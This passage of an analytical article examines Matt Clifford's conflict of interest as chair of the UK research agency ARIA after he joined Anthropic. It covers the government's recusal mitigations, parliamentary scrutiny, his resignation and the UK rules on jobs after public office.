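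Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled the discussions with outside lawyers behind an "ethical wall", the term law firms and banks use for a barrier that keeps information about one client from colleagues who act for another. Such a wall can work well for a single contract because only a few people need to see the papers. But ARIA's chair appoints most of the executives on its board, so those who handled the discussions may have owed their jobs to Clifford.

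The licence was probably the smaller part of the conflict. ARIA's board sets the agency's strategy, and the chair hears about research before it is public. If tests at ARIA's £50 million testbed for AI hardware showed that a start-up's new chip ran large models at half the usual cost, an AI company that knew three months early could place the first big order, or buy part of the start-up before its price rose. Anthropic had good reason to care about advances in AI hardware. In August it had signed a $45 billion deal for computing power with the British firm Nscale, The Next Web reports.

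As an adviser in 2025, Clifford owned small stakes in hundreds of companies, so a decision about any one of them usually mattered little to him. After joining Anthropic, he had a salary, and quite possibly shares, from a single company, though the government has not published whether he received shares. DSIT had required Hogarth to sell his Anthropic shares, and a senior job is a closer tie than a shareholding. The cases differ, however, because Hogarth's organisation tested Anthropic's models and ARIA does not.

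The best argument for letting Clifford stay is that ARIA had managed similar conflicts for years. ARIA's *Our team* page lists Max Jaderberg as a board member. He is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kate Bingham, another member, manages a venture firm that invests in biotechnology. The agency wants people who understand frontier research, and many of them work for companies that could profit from it. But neither Jaderberg nor Bingham chairs the board or has a job that consists mainly of dealing with governments.

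### Two sets of mitigations

BIST assessed the conflict under the Cabinet Office's code of conduct for board members, which also applied to Clifford as an adviser. The August mitigations are known only from short descriptions that differ slightly. McDonald wrote that they included recusal from decisions that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic". An ARIA spokesperson told Sifted that Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic described a recusal from "Anthropic-related business", according to a Guardian report that Byrne quoted in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Anthropic's version is the narrowest of the three, because a decision to fund cheaper AI chips could help Anthropic even if the company was not mentioned.

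After the resignation, the Interim Permanent Secretary agreed a second set for the weeks until 6 November, which McDonald described in much more detail than the first.

| Subject | August mitigations, as summarised | Mitigations until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Discussions and decisions that could affect the AI sector and give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, directly or indirectly |
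| Information | No use of ARIA's information to help Anthropic | The same, with a duty to keep sensitive government information confidential; ARIA must also take care over what it shares |
| Partnerships with Anthropic | No rule described | ARIA may agree none, and Clifford must stay out of papers and discussions about possible ones |
| Publicity | No rule described | He must not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or profile |
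| Anthropic's public statements | No rule described | He must consider whether they conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns |
| Checks | Under review by officials | ARIA reports to the department every two weeks, and its chief executive briefs the whole board |

Some of the later rules may already have existed in August, since McDonald did not list the earlier ones in full.

The fortnightly reports are probably the most useful addition. The National Audit Office had found that few departments checked whether people kept to their mitigations, but ARIA now had to tell BIST each time it used one. The reports would record when Clifford left a meeting, and an official could ask why if several in a row were empty. There was time for three or four reports between 18 September and 6 November. However, Clifford still chaired the agency that sent them, and nobody has published them.

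The briefing also made board members aware of their colleague's promise, so they could notice if he broke it.

The ban on partnerships burdened ARIA rather than Clifford. For two months, the agency could not agree a joint project with one of the world's leading AI companies, however good the project, because of its chair's other job. That was a small burden for two months, but it would have been a strange one for a research funder to accept for a term lasting until 2030. This may be why the August summary mentions no such ban. It is unclear whether the ban would have stopped ARIA from renewing its existing licence, which most people would call a purchase rather than a partnership.

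The September recusal terms are wider than the August ones in most ways. They cover discussions as well as decisions, and choices about the whole AI sector as well as ones about Anthropic. But the word "disproportionate" makes them narrower in one respect. If ARIA's board were deciding whether to fund a new kind of chip that could save AI companies £1 billion a year, and Anthropic did a fifth of the computing involved, Anthropic would save £200 million, a large benefit but one in proportion to its size. Clifford would have had to recuse himself under the August wording, because the decision could plainly be considered to benefit Anthropic. He could probably have stayed under the September wording unless, say, the chip suited Claude much better than rival models.

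The narrower test is also more practical. Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research is about AI or relies on it, so a chair who left whenever Anthropic might gain could have missed much of every meeting. BIST gave an answer to this difficulty, which DSIT had left unresolved in Clifford's 2025 conditions.

Two of the new rules are harder to apply. Clifford could avoid mentioning ARIA when he spoke for Anthropic, but he could do little to stop other people from perceiving a link, since almost every news story about him named both organisations. He also had to judge for himself whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA. His 2025 conditions had left a similar judgement to him.

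McDonald's letter did not bar Clifford from meeting British ministers on Anthropic's behalf during the two months. The ban on preferential access for the company would have applied to such a meeting, but he could still have requested one. A promise to leave contact with British ministers to his colleagues until 6 November would have been easy to keep and check.

### The argument over recusal

Onwurah had raised the matter in the second half of a letter that began with a security incident at OpenAI. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked the government:

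- how it had protected confidence in ARIA's independence
- what assessment it had made before agreeing that Clifford could keep both roles
- how it would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information
- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal

McDonald answered the questions about safeguards and information fairly fully. He confirmed that officials had made an assessment, and he named the code they had used, but he did not explain their conclusion. He did not answer the last question, which was the most important of the four because the government had in effect decided that this conflict was not too serious, and readers could not tell what a more serious one would look like.

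Byrne also asked how much weight the department had given to appearances, whether it would publish the assessments and advice, and whether it would review its rules on people moving between senior public roles and large technology companies. He was annoyed that his committee, which scrutinises BIST, had not heard about the resignation from the department itself. He asked for a reply by 11 September. It is unclear whether Reynolds sent one, though McDonald's letter to Onwurah a week later addressed some of the same points.

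ARIA and Anthropic both defended the original arrangement. ARIA said the department had formally reviewed it and agreed "robust mitigations". Anthropic added that ARIA's executives made the decisions on purchasing and on spending within programmes, Figueiredo reported. That accurately describes how the agency works, and it is a good answer to the fear that Clifford would steer a contract or a grant to his employer. It is a weaker answer to the concern that he could influence strategy. If the board decides to spend less on AI hardware and more on biology, the hardware projects ruled out by that decision will never be submitted for approval.

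McDonald wrote that he was confident in the mitigations for the transition, but he did not say the same of the August ones. He asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how BIST handles conflicts.

Other critics objected to more than the overlap. Beeban Kidron, the crossbench peer who had opposed the government on copyright, welcomed the resignation and told the Guardian that rebuilding trust required a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens. According to The Next Web's summary, Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, worried that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Leaving ARIA did not address this objection, since Clifford took the same knowledge to Anthropic either way.

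Tom Darling criticised the move on political grounds in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI*. Clifford had advised ministers to build up Britain's own AI industry, then went to work for an American company. Darling thought this was typical of a technology sector that treats Britain as an outpost of the United States. He quoted Dom Hallas, who leads the Startup Coalition, congratulating Anthropic on remaining the "most British-coded major lab". Hallas is not neutral, because Entrepreneur First supports his group. But Darling's criticism is about Clifford's choice of employer, and no conflict-of-interest rule could or should require a former adviser to work only for British companies.

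Critics argued that Clifford should not have been in a position where people had to trust him to keep his two jobs apart. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly, and The Next Web found no evidence that he had.

### Forced out or his own choice

According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford to stand down. Clifford presented the decision as his own. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work", and McDonald quoted a similar line from Clifford's resignation letter.

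The two accounts are compatible. Clifford intended to keep both posts on 2 September but had changed his mind by the 6th. The only known change in those four days was that people had started to object, so the criticism was almost certainly the reason. Onwurah's select committee could ask questions and call witnesses, but only the government could have ended his appointment, and there is no sign that it tried. According to Jones, Reynolds asked him to carry on until 6 November so that the search for a successor could begin. A minister who had privately demanded his resignation might still have asked for that to avoid leaving the post vacant, but one would not expect the request if the government had lost confidence in him.

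Parliament held no vote or hearing. One committee chair wrote one letter, and the story was already in the newspapers, so The Next Web exaggerated when it wrote that Parliament had undone the department's work in days. It is still a little surprising that an arrangement officials had spent weeks preparing did not last a weekend. They may have asked whether Clifford could keep the two jobs apart but thought too little about whether people outside government would believe it.

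### The rules on jobs after public office

Britain has a separate system, the Business Appointment Rules, for former ministers, civil servants, special advisers, diplomats and members of the armed forces who go to work for a company. For up to two years after leaving, the more senior among them must ask for advice or approval before taking an outside job. The reviewer considers whether the job is a reward for past favours, whether the employer would gain from confidential information, and whether the applicant would exploit old contacts. The usual remedies are a waiting period and a ban on lobbying the government. The rules are not law, and a former minister who ignores them mainly risks embarrassment.

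The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed the most senior cases until October 2025, when Starmer's government closed it after years of complaints that it was powerless. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over the cases of former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those of the most senior officials and special advisers. Departments decide the rest. The government also announced that former ministers who seriously broke the rules could lose their severance pay.

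An unpaid direct appointee belongs to none of these groups, so the rules apply to him only if his department writes them into his terms. Sarah Munby told peers in 2023 that people appointed to the AI Taskforce would be subject to them. That may have included Clifford, who was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and later of the Institute's. It is unclear when he gave up that seat, which matters because the Institute tests Anthropic's models. McDonald did not mention the seat or the Business Appointment Rules in his letter, which dealt only with ARIA.

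DSIT published only one time limit for Clifford's work as the Prime Minister's adviser, a ten-week limit on his part in Entrepreneur First's investments. It did not cover new jobs. In June 2025 he announced that he would leave the adviser post at the end of July but keep the chair at ARIA, Research Live reported. Anthropic's announcement came about 57 weeks after he left the adviser post, more than five times the length of the limit.

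Rishi Sunak's case shows what a review might have considered. The former Prime Minister became a senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had last had access to government information 14 months earlier, that the government had since changed, and that the Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. The letter also placed weight on his assurance that he would not advise the company on particular British policies.

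Clifford moved to Anthropic 13 months after he stopped advising the government, a gap almost as long as Sunak's. His case was harder on the other points. The government had not changed party, and ministers were still carrying out the plan he wrote. In February 2025, while he was advising Starmer, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its AI in public services. Nothing published shows what part he played in that, if any, but a reviewer would have asked. Sunak had promised to keep away from British policy, but Clifford's new job was to deal with governments, including the one he had advised.

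Clifford was also still chair of ARIA when Anthropic hired him, and was still receiving new information in that role, so there was no gap between his access to that information and his new job. The Business Appointment Rules are designed for people who leave government before taking a job. Because Clifford took the job first, officials had to use the code for board members instead, which is meant for conflicts of interest during a person's time in office.

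The conditions in McDonald's letter applied only while Clifford was chair of ARIA. He presumably still has to keep ARIA's secrets, but no published rule prevents him from lobbying the British government now that he has left. If the government had given him the two-year lobbying ban that former ministers usually receive, he could not have lobbied it for Anthropic until the end of July 2027, counting from the end of his time as adviser, or until November 2028, counting from his last day at ARIA. He could still have done most of his job, because Anthropic has many other governments to talk to and colleagues could have dealt with the British one.

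### After the resignation

Clifford had left ARIA by the start of December, when its website no longer listed him, although nothing on the site confirms that he left on exactly 6 November. The page gave a total of seven non-executive directors but named only six, none of them as chair, so the seventh place is most likely the chair's.

No successor had been announced by early December, three months after Clifford resigned. That is not unusually slow for appointing a chair, but it means the two-month transition was too short for the purpose Reynolds gave for it. McDonald had promised only that BIST would begin the appointment process in that time. It is not clear who has led the board since.

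The government does not appear to have published the conflict-of-interest assessment that Onwurah and Byrne asked about. McDonald did not attach it to his letter or explain why he had left it out. Commercial details about the licence might justify removing a few lines, but the main argument would be easy to publish, and there is less reason to protect Clifford's privacy now that he has left. Publishing it would show whether officials had considered asking him to leave when his first term ended.

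The outcome of the review of BIST's procedures is also unclear. McDonald had asked officials only to "consider options" with the Cabinet Office and other departments. He set no deadline and did not promise to publish the result. BIST will have to use whatever procedures it now has when it chooses the next chair, because many of the people best qualified to lead ARIA will also have investments or jobs in the industries it funds.
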